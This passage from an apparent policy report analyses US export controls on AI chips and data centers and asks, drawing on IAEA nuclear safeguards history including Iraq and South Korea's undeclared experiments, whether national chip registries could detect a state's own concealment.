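To see how the tests work, suppose Tarn is outside the United States and its T-80s, at 16,000 TPP each, are controlled chips. Together, 750 T-80s make exactly 12 million TPP, so the 751st crosses the threshold.

| Tarn's customer | T-80 chips | Aggregate TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Shanghai company, at Colne only | 700 | 11.2 million | No |
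| The same company, half at Ashby and half at Colne | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes, if the sites are linked |
| Two unrelated Shanghai companies | 400 each | 6.4 million each | Unclear |
| The German subsidiary of a Shanghai company | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| A Norwegian company training a model for a Shanghai company | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |

Data centers are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Without this provision, Tarn could have avoided the rule by splitting a customer's chips between its two sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether to add together the access of separate restricted customers, so the third case is uncertain. The German subsidiary is covered because of its parent. The Norwegian case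 depends on the rule's preamble, which extends the restriction to customers that train models for companies from restricted countries or provide models to them.

The threshold is a sum of chip ratings and does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A Shanghai company could rent 700 T-80s all year, for 36,400 chip-weeks of computing, and stay under the limit, but renting 800 for a single week, or 800 chip-weeks, would put it over. This seems a crude way to identify who could have trained a large model. A limit on chip-hours would be more accurate, but operators would have to keep usage records and someone would have to check them.

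An older control can apply below the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now applies a provision on chips "for an entity" from a restricted country when such a company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50 percent of its computing power. For example, a Chinese customer using 400 of a site's 600 H100s has access to only 6.3 million TPP but uses two-thirds of the site. BIS says the provision has always meant this and tells companies that violated it to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give companies a good argument that they could not have known about this reading.

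### Records that stay with the seller

Applying any of these tests requires knowing who the customers are, and the rule gives that job first to the sellers of chips and servers. A seller must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and must be able to show it to BIS. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centers therefore have a strong reason to answer, since they may not get their chips otherwise.

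The duties continue after delivery. If a data center starts to serve a restricted customer above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers anyone who holds or is responsible for the hardware, so an operator can need a license even if another company imported the chips. The rule makes no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

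Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026) advises operators to track how much computing power they allocate to each group of customers across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that prohibit resale to restricted countries and give the operator a right to audit. Katten says opaque arrangements with resellers and brokers can trigger the license requirement even in an allied country. In the Bexley example, Tarn would need a contract that requires Bexley to identify its 20 customers and their owners.

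An operator that followed this advice would have much of the customer information a registry authority would want. But it would keep those records itself or pass them to its chip supplier, and BIS would see them only if it asked or if someone applied for a license. In nuclear terms, this is closest to level I assurance, since BIS looks at companies' procedures and does not routinely check the results. If Tarn's largest restricted customer has 700 chips, Tarn may never have to tell BIS about it.

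Suppliers do have to report on use under one exemption. The license requirement does not apply to computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to shoppers and social media users. To rely on the exemption, the supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much aggregate TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made. Katten points out that the exemption seems to conflict with the preamble, which describes such operators obtaining a license after 90 days.

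The 90-day transition period applies to data centers that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before publication. To continue, they must have a license by 17 February 2027, not just a pending application. Those that miss the deadline face future export restrictions. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million TPP threshold. The applications could give BIS its first systematic view of which foreign data centers serve Chinese companies on a large scale, though it would cover only those that choose to apply.

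### Monthly reports on five countries

The rule looks most like nuclear accounting in its treatment of shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, so controlled chips sent to or moved within these countries now need a license whatever their use. Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies.

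When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. It also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These governments therefore have a reason to know what is on their territory. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

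Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement, provided that BIS receives a monthly report. The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips files it, and a summary in the National Law Review (2026) lists the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
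- the product name, stock number and export classification
- the TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The report is due by the first business day of the following month. If the Thai subsidiary of an American cloud company received 800 chips on 10 March 2027, the seller would have to report by 1 April. For uranium delivered on the same day, the IAEA would expect the state's report by 30 April.

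In other respects, the reports are less like nuclear material accounting. They don't list serial numbers, so BIS could not tell one of the 800 chips from a replacement. They cover transactions, so they would probably not show the subsidiary moving 300 of the chips to another of its buildings in Thailand. BIS could add up the reports into a kind of book inventory of American companies' chips in the five countries. But the reports don't cover chips that arrived before the rule or chips that owners later scrapped, and there is no physical inventory to compare them with.

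The data center itself files nothing in this arrangement. The AI Diffusion Rule's approval program for data centers required approved companies to file reports, but BIS abolished that program in the same rule. A more general approval program for trusted foreign buyers remains.

### Where the rule stops

The new data center control does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 800 H100s in Virginia without triggering the control. A registry would have to include the United States, which hosts more AI computing power than any other country.

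The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority to cover cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, but BIS has gone ahead with the rule anyway. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of it. The requirements for physical shipments seem better supported than the requirement that a foreign operator get a license before using chips it already has to serve a new customer.

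According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. It is too early to say whether BIS will want the data for its own work, as the agencies behind the American nuclear database do.

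### What the United States proposed in 2024

The United States came closer to domestic reporting in September 2024, when BIS proposed quarterly reports from American companies that trained very large AI models or owned very large computing clusters. This followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for companies to report the location and total computing power of each such cluster. The proposal covered clusters that had fast connections between machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second.

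That is a much higher bar than the one in the November 2026 rule. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

10^20 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

At this precision, the bar was about 133 times the new threshold, and very few sites had reached it in 2024. Tarn, with 10,800 chips, would have been far below it. The proposal would have given the government a short list of the largest sites and their owners, but not a registry of chips. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule, and the quarterly reports never began.

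The other proposal, which the Commerce Department made in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it. The customer checks went back to an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so they did not depend entirely on Biden's order. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed.

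Both this proposal and the customer checks in the November rule are modeled on banking, where "know your customer" laws require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed applying such rules to cloud companies. Providers would identify only customers who use more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government.

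Customer reports from cloud providers would fill the gap left by a list of chips, because they would track users rather than hardware. However, each provider sees only its own part of a customer's activity. A company could rent 400 H100s from each of three providers, for a total of 1,200, and no provider would see more than 400. The government would notice only if it combined the reports and the providers reported customers well below the limit it cared about. Training one model across three providers is harder than training it in one place, which makes this evasion less attractive but does not rule it out.

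The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since applied the idea to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, set conditions for exporting certain chips to Chinese buyers, including a requirement that the buyer have customer checks that prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS thus relies on companies in China to screen users, and it will have difficulty verifying that screening from Washington.

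### Asking the chip where it is

The Chip Security Act would obtain one registry field, location, from the hardware by directing BIS to require a means of verifying where exported advanced chips are. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also have required exporters to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was not at its declared location or that someone had tampered with it.

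One way to verify location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, since light covers 3,000 kilometers in that time and the signal has to travel both ways. The owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. To fake a nearby location, the owner would need to extract the key and put it in a machine closer to the server.

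A circle with a 1,500-kilometer radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Bangkok. A faster reply would narrow the circle, and several servers could narrow it further, but the method is better at showing that a chip is outside China than at identifying its building. That would be enough for export control, but a registry would still need the operator to report the site and rack. The registry could use the remote check to catch reports that were wrong by a thousand kilometers or more.

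In early October 2026 the act was still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it with overwhelming support, and the Senate's annual defense authorization bill included a companion version, according to the briefing on Mondaq. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Energy databases and other sources

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database. A site with about 500 AI chips would meet this threshold. Operators report the site's name, owner, operator and municipality, along with its floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat and data traffic. They also give an overall figure for server capacity. Sites used exclusively for defense or civil protection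 are exempt.

The database does not record how many AI chips a site has, their models or serial numbers, or who rents them. A Commission proposal described in DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* likewise deals with energy and water.

These reports could still help a registry authority decide which buildings to ask about. The European minimum is half the one megawatt that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a registry of data centers, so it would include some sites their version would miss. The authority could also use the reported power figures for Scher and Thiergart's check of a site's power against its registered chips. If a site reported 300 chips and used ten megawatts, an inspector would want to know what else was using the power, though it might be ordinary servers.

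The United States has no legally binding energy standards specifically for private data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An energy regulator is therefore less likely to have a full list of these buildings that an American registry could start from.

In China, commercial data center operators need a telecommunications license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In 2025 the ministry published a plan to connect public computing resources across the country and give them standard identifiers, so that users could find and rent spare capacity. This could become the basis of a registry, but a list made for renting out capacity would probably leave out military clusters and machines that companies keep for their own use.

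Some host countries have accepted reporting duties as a condition of getting chips. American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 included strict security and reporting requirements for selected users. The supplier's government gets the information under such agreements, but the host government may need its own law to get the same figures.

The table compares what these measures would contribute to a registry. Of the routine filings listed, only the monthly reports and the European database are in force, and neither includes serial numbers. BIS can carry out end-use checks abroad, usually with the host government's cooperation, but these checks are separate from the reports.

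| Measure | Status | Registry fields it fills | Who receives them | Routine on-site check of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports on five countries | In force | Model, performance, quantity, buyer and parent, destination, date | BIS | No |
| Customer checks under the November 2026 rule | In force | Customers and their owners | Seller, which must be able to show BIS | No |
| Recommender-system report | In force | Customer, total performance, use | BIS | No |
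| Cluster reports proposed in 2024 | Never final | Owner, location, total performance | BIS | No |
| Cloud customer identification proposed in 2024 | Never final | Customer, and use in some cases | Cloud provider, with some reports to the Commerce Department | No |
| Chip Security Act | Bill in October 2026 | Approximate location | BIS, if the exporter learns of a discrepancy | No, remote check |
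| European energy database | In force | Site, owner, operator | European Commission, in some cases through member states | No |

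## Can accounts kept by a state reveal that state's own violations?

Most of the reporting duties described so far fall on companies. A national registry would add a government office that checks the companies' reports and vouches for them to an international body. This is useful when a company is cheating, but less useful when the government is, because the office works for that government.

A government that wants a secret stock of chips also writes the declaration that should list them. It licenses the operators, so they have good reason not to contradict it. It pays the officials who check the operators' figures, and it can classify any document that would embarrass it. Even level II assurance offers no protection, because the government also employs the people who verify the operators' accounts. It can also fill a secret data center with chips it never registered. An inspector who only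 reads declarations cannot tell a false one from a true one.

The governments that first proposed nuclear safeguards conceded much of this objection. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, quote a November 1945 declaration in which the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for inspections but warned that no system of safeguards could by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from making atomic weapons. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, inspectors work with the cooperation of national authorities "in theory and in the vast majority of cases in practice", but the objection concerns the cases in which those authorities do not cooperate.

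### Three ways to cheat

A government can falsify the figures for a declared site, run an undeclared site, or obtain uranium or chips without recording them. It may well combine these methods, and some combinations are much easier to detect from the accounts than others.

Suppose the state reports 5,000 chips at a site that holds 4,000, having moved the other 1,000 to a military base. An inspector who counts the racks herself will find the shortage, whatever the operator and the registry authority have written. For uranium, she would weigh containers and take samples. The state can install dummy servers, but then it has to deceive her instruments as well as fill in a form. Independent measurement is a good test of correctness and works about as well against a government as against a company, but it doesn't show where the missing chips went.

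If a secret site gets its chips from a smuggler or a domestic factory rather than from declared sites, the accounts at every declared site will still balance. The registry can omit 100,000 chips even if every entry in it is correct. Counting chips at the listed addresses cannot show that the registry is complete, because it cannot rule out chips elsewhere.

A state could also use unrecorded material at a declared site. Carlson and colleagues describe how a state could produce plutonium by putting undeclared uranium into or around the core of a declared reactor. All the reactor's own fuel would still be there. The equivalent for chips would be a rack of unregistered machines in a registered data hall.

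| What the government does | What a count at declared sites shows | What the inspector still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves registered chips to a secret site and leaves the entries unchanged | A shortage | Evidence of where the chips went |
| Puts unregistered chips in a declared site | A surplus, if she looks up chips from the racks in the list | Evidence of where the chips came from |
| Puts unregistered chips in a secret site | Nothing | Evidence from outside the accounts |

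### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. By 1991 the IAEA had been carrying out such agreements for about two decades. Its inspectors verified the material a state had declared at its declared facilities. They also looked for undeclared production inside those facilities, especially at research reactors, but did not look for nuclear material elsewhere in the country.

Iraq built an undeclared nuclear establishment alongside its declared one. The IAEA did not detect it, and Iraq's weapons program came to light only in 1991, after the Gulf War. In the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), the agency's director general linked the failure to the IAEA's focus on declared material and facilities. A more careful count of Iraq's declared uranium would probably have made no difference. Undeclared nuclear work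 has since come to light in several other countries, including Romania, Taiwan, South Korea and Egypt, but it was Iraq that made the IAEA change its methods.

There is still a dispute about whether the IAEA was always entitled to look beyond declared material. The IAEA holds that the basic agreement covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", declared or not. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), a blog post answering a prominent defender of that position, calls it revisionist, traces it to the aftermath of the Gulf War, and says the United States championed it on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The text favors the IAEA, since the drafters of INFCIRC/153 considered limiting inspection to material the state had reported and rejected the idea. But for twenty years the IAEA looked only at declared material, which gave the critics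 some evidence for their view. The drafters of a chip treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that inspectors may look for unregistered chips.

### Programme 93+2

At the end of 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a reform effort meant to take two years. According to the IAEA, one aim was to find a technical and legal basis for checking that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

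The agency divided the measures into those it could take under existing agreements and those that might require new powers. It could already ask for the designs of new plants earlier, use satellite images and take environmental samples. A laboratory can test dust wiped from a surface, for example, for traces of nuclear work that the state has not declared. All these methods produce evidence that does not come from the state's own accounts.

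The new powers went into the additional protocol, which lets inspectors go beyond the agreed points in a plant. They can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice. They can also visit waste stores and the mines, laboratories and equipment makers that the state now has to declare, and take environmental samples outside declared locations when the IAEA thinks it necessary. The protocol also simplifies the appointment of inspectors and provides them with multiple-entry visas. A visa delay of a few weeks could otherwise give a government time to move things it wants to hide.

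The IAEA also changed how it evaluates its findings, from judging each plant separately to asking how the state as a whole could obtain material for a weapon. For each state it works out the technically plausible routes, without judging whether the government intends to take any of them. The 2013 report gives the example of a country whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. That country could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant, so the IAEA would look for signs of such a plant. It might take samples at research institutes, ask for access to other places and study what the country's scientists are working on.

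A similar analysis for chips might begin with a country that buys all its chips abroad. Its government could smuggle in extra chips, write off working ones as broken, or move registered ones out of a declared site. To check for all three, inspectors would need the foreign makers' sales records, access to the scrapped chips, and their own counts of the registered ones. If the country opened a chip factory, inspectors would also have to check for undeclared chips made there, even if nothing had changed at its data centers.

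The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the difference between correctness and completeness. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It draws the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material did, only for states that also have an additional protocol in force and for which it has completed the necessary evaluation. In 2013 it was applying individually designed approaches to 53 states with the broader conclusion. An inspectorate that could visit only registered data centers could draw only the narrower kind of conclusion, that the registered chips are where the government says they are.

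### What the declaration is good for

One reason to still require declarations from a government is that they make concealment a violation. If a state must declare its data centers, a hidden one is a breach whatever it is for, and an inspector who finds it doesn't have to show that its owner was using it for something forbidden, as they would without the duty to declare. In July 1991, the Board of Governors condemned Iraq for failing to declare nuclear material and activities.

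A declaration also commits the government to details that other evidence can contradict. North Korea's first declaration did not match what the IAEA found when it checked. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board called for access to more information and to two additional sites, which North Korea did not provide. On 1 April, with the sites still unsearched and North Korea refusing to explain the mismatch, the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion, and decided to report the matter to the UN Security Council.

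To hide a violation, a government has to keep its records consistent with one another. Hiding 1,000 chips that it imported legally might mean changing the customs entry, the importer's accounts, the operator's inventory, the repair log and the electricity records. Harack, Trager and colleagues rely on this difficulty in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) when they discuss how one state could check that another has shared complete information. They suggest that a state may find it easy to manipulate one kind of evidence but hard to manipulate many kinds at once.

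Comparing records can help reveal a state's violations, but how much it helps depends on who keeps the records. A government can order its own offices to falsify their records consistently, so ten matching files from one government may be little better evidence than one. It has no such control over a foreign chipmaker's invoices, another country's export data or satellite photographs. Harack and colleagues doubt that interviewing witnesses and protecting whistleblowers would work in high-stakes cases, because a state can staff a secret project with loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen it.

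One advantage with chips is that the world's supply is finite. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of it inspectors can account for, the less is left for secret use. The remainder may still be large. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to stay untraced, which would equip more than 90 companies the size of Tarn Data.

### 50,000 shipped, 42,000 registered

When countries trade with each other, inspectors can draw on records from both governments. Supplier countries were also the first to check on nuclear buyers. Before the IAEA existed, Carlson and colleagues write, some of them sent their own inspectors to see how buyers were using the nuclear material and equipment they had exported.

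Suppose one state reports that it shipped 50,000 AI chips to another last year, and the second state's registry shows 42,000 new arrivals. The difference of 8,000 is 16 percent of the shipments, which is far too much for a typing error but could still have an innocent explanation.

| Explanation | Who is at fault | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips left in December and arrived in January | Nobody | Carriers' and customs dates, and entries in the next register |
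| The buyer sent them on to a third country with permission | Nobody | Customs exit records, and the third country's registry |
| Faulty chips went back to the maker | Nobody | The maker's records of returns |
| Small buyers don't have to register | Nobody | The maker's and distributors' sales records |
| An operator installed chips but did not register them | The operator | A surplus in a site count, and more power use than the registered chips explain |
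| A company smuggled the chips abroad | The company | Sales to a buyer with no data center, and arrival records with no installation |
| The importing government has them at a secret site | The importing government | Proof of arrival, a site count with no surplus, and power use or satellite images that suggest an undeclared data center |
| The exporting government kept the chips and reported them as shipped | The exporting government | No matching sale in the maker's records, and no carrier or arrival records |

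The first step is to check the serial numbers of the missing chips. Suppose that of 8,000 missing chips, 2,400 were in transit at the end of the year, 1,600 appear in a third country's registry, 600 went back to the maker and 400 belong to exempt small buyers. That leaves 3,000 unaccounted for.

The maker says it sold all 3,000 chips to one distributor in the importing state, and the shipping company recorded unloading them at the port. The exporting government therefore seems to have told the truth, and the chips reached the country. But the importing state's customs service has no entry for them. Either somebody got them past customs or somebody removed the entry, and the file looks the same in both cases.

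Inspectors count the chips at the declared sites and find no surplus, which rules out late paperwork. At about one kilowatt each, 3,000 chips draw three megawatts, which would be hard to notice on a national grid. A satellite image might show new cooling equipment on a warehouse roof, but an analyst would need a reason to look at that warehouse. Larger violations would be easier to detect by these methods, since 300,000 chips would need 300 megawatts and very large buildings.

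The inspectors still don't know whether a smuggler or the government has the chips, but they have a list of 3,000 serial numbers, a port, a date and the name of a distributor. An innocent government has strong reason to help them search the distributor's premises. If it refuses, it is in much the same position as North Korea in 1993.

Comparing totals alone would be much weaker than matching serial numbers. If the importing state had registered 3,000 chips smuggled from somewhere else, the gap between the two totals would shrink by 3,000 and the missing chips would seem to be accounted for. Without serial numbers, the monthly reports to BIS on five countries could not be used for this matching. The method also assumes that the exporter and the importer are not working together. Two allied governments could leave the same shipment out of both sets of accounts, and only the maker, the factory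 or the carrier would then have a record of it.

### Chips a state makes for itself

If the chips come from a factory in the same country, there is no exporter to keep separate records. The state controls the factory, the buyer and the registry, so the factory's sales records are not an independent check on the registry.

An inspector could try to estimate production from the factory's equipment and supplies. Chips come from wafers, thin discs of silicon, and some of the chips on each wafer don't work. Suppose a factory uses 5,000 wafers a year for AI chips, with room for 60 chips on each, and the state reports that half of the chips work:

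5,000 × 60 × 0.50 = 150,000 chips

If the true share is 60 percent, the output is larger:

5,000 × 60 × 0.60 = 180,000 chips

The state could hide 30,000 working chips a year by reporting them as rejects, while still declaring every building and wafer. Chips are otherwise easier to account for than uranium, but not at the factory, because a real loss and a diversion can look alike in the records there.

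The obvious remedy is to put inspectors inside the factory to count the rejected chips and watch them being destroyed. But Harack and colleagues expect companies and their governments to resist close verification of advanced chip production, because the methods are among their most valuable secrets.

Inspectors could also track the machines used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography equipment needed for the most advanced chips, so its sales records would help to show how much a country could produce. They would be less useful for a state that makes slightly older chips on older machines or learns to build its own machines. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production could make an account based on known chips misleading. They add that money and skilled workers are also finite, so a country that puts more of both into known factories has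 less left for hidden ones. Inspectors may be able to estimate the risk roughly from this, but they could not check the estimate against serial numbers.

### Who would be bound?

Nuclear inspectors have little experience with accounts kept by the most powerful states. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) accept safeguards only voluntarily, under agreements that cover much less than comprehensive safeguards agreements do.

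In 1962, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, the IAEA began applying safeguards at four reactors that the United States had submitted voluntarily. Later agreements with the weapon states were partly a response to complaints from other countries, which did not want to be the only ones with inspectors in their civilian nuclear industries. They were not meant to detect secret bomb programs. A shortage of nuclear material at an inspected American plant might be embarrassing, but the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not try to show that it has no undeclared material. The record of voluntary safeguards therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a weapon state's accounts would reveal its own violations.

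The computing power of the United States and China matters most for AI. If the two countries joined a chip agreement on the terms they have in the nuclear system, each could choose which data centers to offer for inspection and leave out its military ones. An international body might then have the rack number of every chip in a small importing country but no count of the chips in either of the two largest programs. The agreement would still help with smuggling, but it would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

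The United States and China would also have different evidence for checking each other. China's purchases of American-designed chips create sales records outside China, although smuggling makes those records incomplete. Chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei may have no such records if a Chinese factory makes them. American companies design many of the leading chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their production, so China could compare an American registry with records held outside the United States, though it might not trust records from Taiwan.

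### What rivals could verify

Harack and colleagues assume that each state wants to show it is complying but would cheat if it thought it could get away with it. The United States and China have this kind of relationship, but the report does not specify particular states and is not a plan for those two.

Observation from outside is not enough to verify rules on how states develop and use AI. Satellite images show roughly how big a data center is, but not what its chips are computing. Spies may learn more, but a government that reveals what they found may also reveal how they found it, so it may be unable to use its best evidence in public. Outside observation can still support a system of declarations and inspections by making it riskier for a state to leave something out.

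Secrecy makes inspection difficult, because a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to have a list of their locations. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the visits themselves. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, and an inspector walking through a data center would see little beyond the layout, machines and connections being checked. Because there are too many chips for frequent full counts, Harack and colleagues suggest a thorough first inspection followed by random visits, checks after maintenance and visits to sites the other side has challenged.

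One option for the most sensitive sites is monitoring equipment that would report on the chips while concealing their exact location. A registry could also record who is responsible for a chip instead of its address. A government would publicly accept that responsibility and prove its claims about the chip when challenged. This would suit a military better than reporting a rack number, but it would make simple counting harder because inspectors could not visit the site unannounced.

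Relying on a national registry authority's findings would be what Harack and colleagues call indirect verification, in which a domestic body stands between the inspected state and the inspector. They expect the inspected state to prefer this because it protects secrets, and the inspecting state to prefer direct access because the information is more reliable, but they do not take a side. Indirect verification seems unlikely to be enough between rivals. A Chinese inspector might use the American registry as a list of what to count, but would be unlikely to accept an American official's assurance that the count had been done.

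Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This is more encouraging for data centers that inspectors know about than for hidden ones. For hidden sites, Harack and colleagues rely on intelligence, comparisons between different kinds of evidence, and the finite supply of chips, all of which leave some sites undetected.

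How much that matters depends on the agreement. If it restricted only training runs that needed 100,000 chips, the 3,000 missing chips in the trade example would be a minor problem. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, which sets a threshold of 16 H100s, the same 3,000 chips could be used to build more than 150 illegal clusters. The tolerable number of missing chips may also fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip.

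## What did the national authorities miss in South Korea and Egypt?

The undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt took place in official research laboratories, on a far smaller scale than the secret program that Iraq's government ran and IAEA inspectors overlooked. South Korea's government said its scientists had acted without its knowledge, and Egypt's said it had been unsure what it had to report. If these accounts are even roughly true, the national authorities failed at the job the Tokyo experts had set them in 1973, which was to catch unauthorized use of nuclear material by people under the state's control.

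### Lasers at a government laboratory

On 23 August 2004 South Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration under the additional protocol, which had taken effect there in February. It also admitted that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government-funded laboratory, had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The government said it had discovered this only in June 2004.

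The scientists had heated uranium metal until it evaporated and aimed lasers at the vapor. When the lasers are tuned correctly, uranium-235 atoms absorb the light and lose an electron, while most uranium-238 atoms do not. An electric field can then pull the charged atoms onto a plate. KAERI was developing the technique to separate isotopes of other elements, such as gadolinium, that have nothing to do with bombs.

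The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (November 2004) reports that KAERI produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal. The average enrichment was 10.2 percent, so the product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, while a bomb takes kilograms. But some of it reached 77 percent, far above anything a power reactor needs.

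South Korea first described three enrichment experiments, conducted in January and February 2000. The IAEA concluded that the enrichment runs had continued in May, and that KAERI had carried out at least ten related uranium experiments since 1993. According to South Korea, about 14 scientists took part and only KAERI's president had authorized the work.

In the 1980s South Korean scientists made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal, which went unreported. The uranium for the laser experiments came from imported phosphate rock. The August declaration left out some of this conversion work, and the IAEA learned of the omitted work only through its own inspections. Inspectors verified the 133 kilograms of metal that remained, but they could not confirm how much had originally been made, because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994 and there was no book inventory to compare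 with the remaining metal.

In October 2004 South Korea declared another experiment, after the IAEA asked about information it had found in open sources. Between 1979 and 1981, scientists had tried to enrich uranium chemically, using 700 grams of uranium oxide powder. They were aiming for reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent but reached 0.72 percent, barely above natural uranium.

### A false entry in the reactor's accounts

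KAERI's plutonium experiment is more instructive about accounting because it began with material that had already been recorded. In 1981 KAERI made a miniature fuel assembly of five rods, containing about 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, and sent it to a research reactor at its site in Seoul. Depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment, is nearly all uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium in a running reactor.

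| Date | What happened to the assembly | What South Korea told the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | KAERI moved it to the Seoul reactor | It had moved |
| July–December 1981 | It spent 82 days under irradiation | The reactor had irradiated it |
| April–May 1982 | Scientists dissolved it and tried to extract plutonium | Nothing |
| 31 May 1982 | Only solution and waste remained | It was in the reactor core |
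| 30 September 1983 | Only solution and waste remained | It was a discarded, unirradiated assembly |
| 1987 | KAERI moved the solution and the equipment to Daejeon | Nothing |

An inspector who checked the core against the May 1982 list would have found one assembly missing. The September 1983 entry removed that risk by taking the assembly out of the records, so nobody had to present it for inspection. The entry also contradicted South Korea's own report that the assembly had been irradiated.

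In 2004 South Korea estimated that the assembly had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium and that less than 40 milligrams had ended up in the solution. It said that the scientists had acted out of their own curiosity and that no operating records of the experiment survived. The IAEA's preliminary view was that KAERI had tried the experiment only once.

The IAEA found the first evidence of the experiment in November 1997, when it detected two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. No declared activity could explain them. This kind of sampling was new, so the IAEA treated the result with caution. It did not raise the matter with South Korea until December 1999, and South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Further samples confirmed the finding in October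 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation that December. South Korea admitted the experiment in a letter of 31 March 2004, more than six years after the IAEA found the first two particles.

South Korea's own inspectors seem to have uncovered none of this. IAEA sampling revealed the plutonium, IAEA inspections revealed part of the conversion work, open sources revealed the chemical experiment, and preparing a new declaration revealed the laser enrichment.

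### Who knew?

*South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) attributes the timing of KAERI's confession to the additional protocol. Once the protocol took effect, the Ministry of Science and Technology had 180 days to submit a detailed declaration, and IAEA inspectors would be able to take dust samples at KAERI. The laboratory had apparently believed it could keep the laser experiments secret because they involved so little uranium. With sampling coming, it told the ministry about them in late June 2004, a date that matches the government's account.

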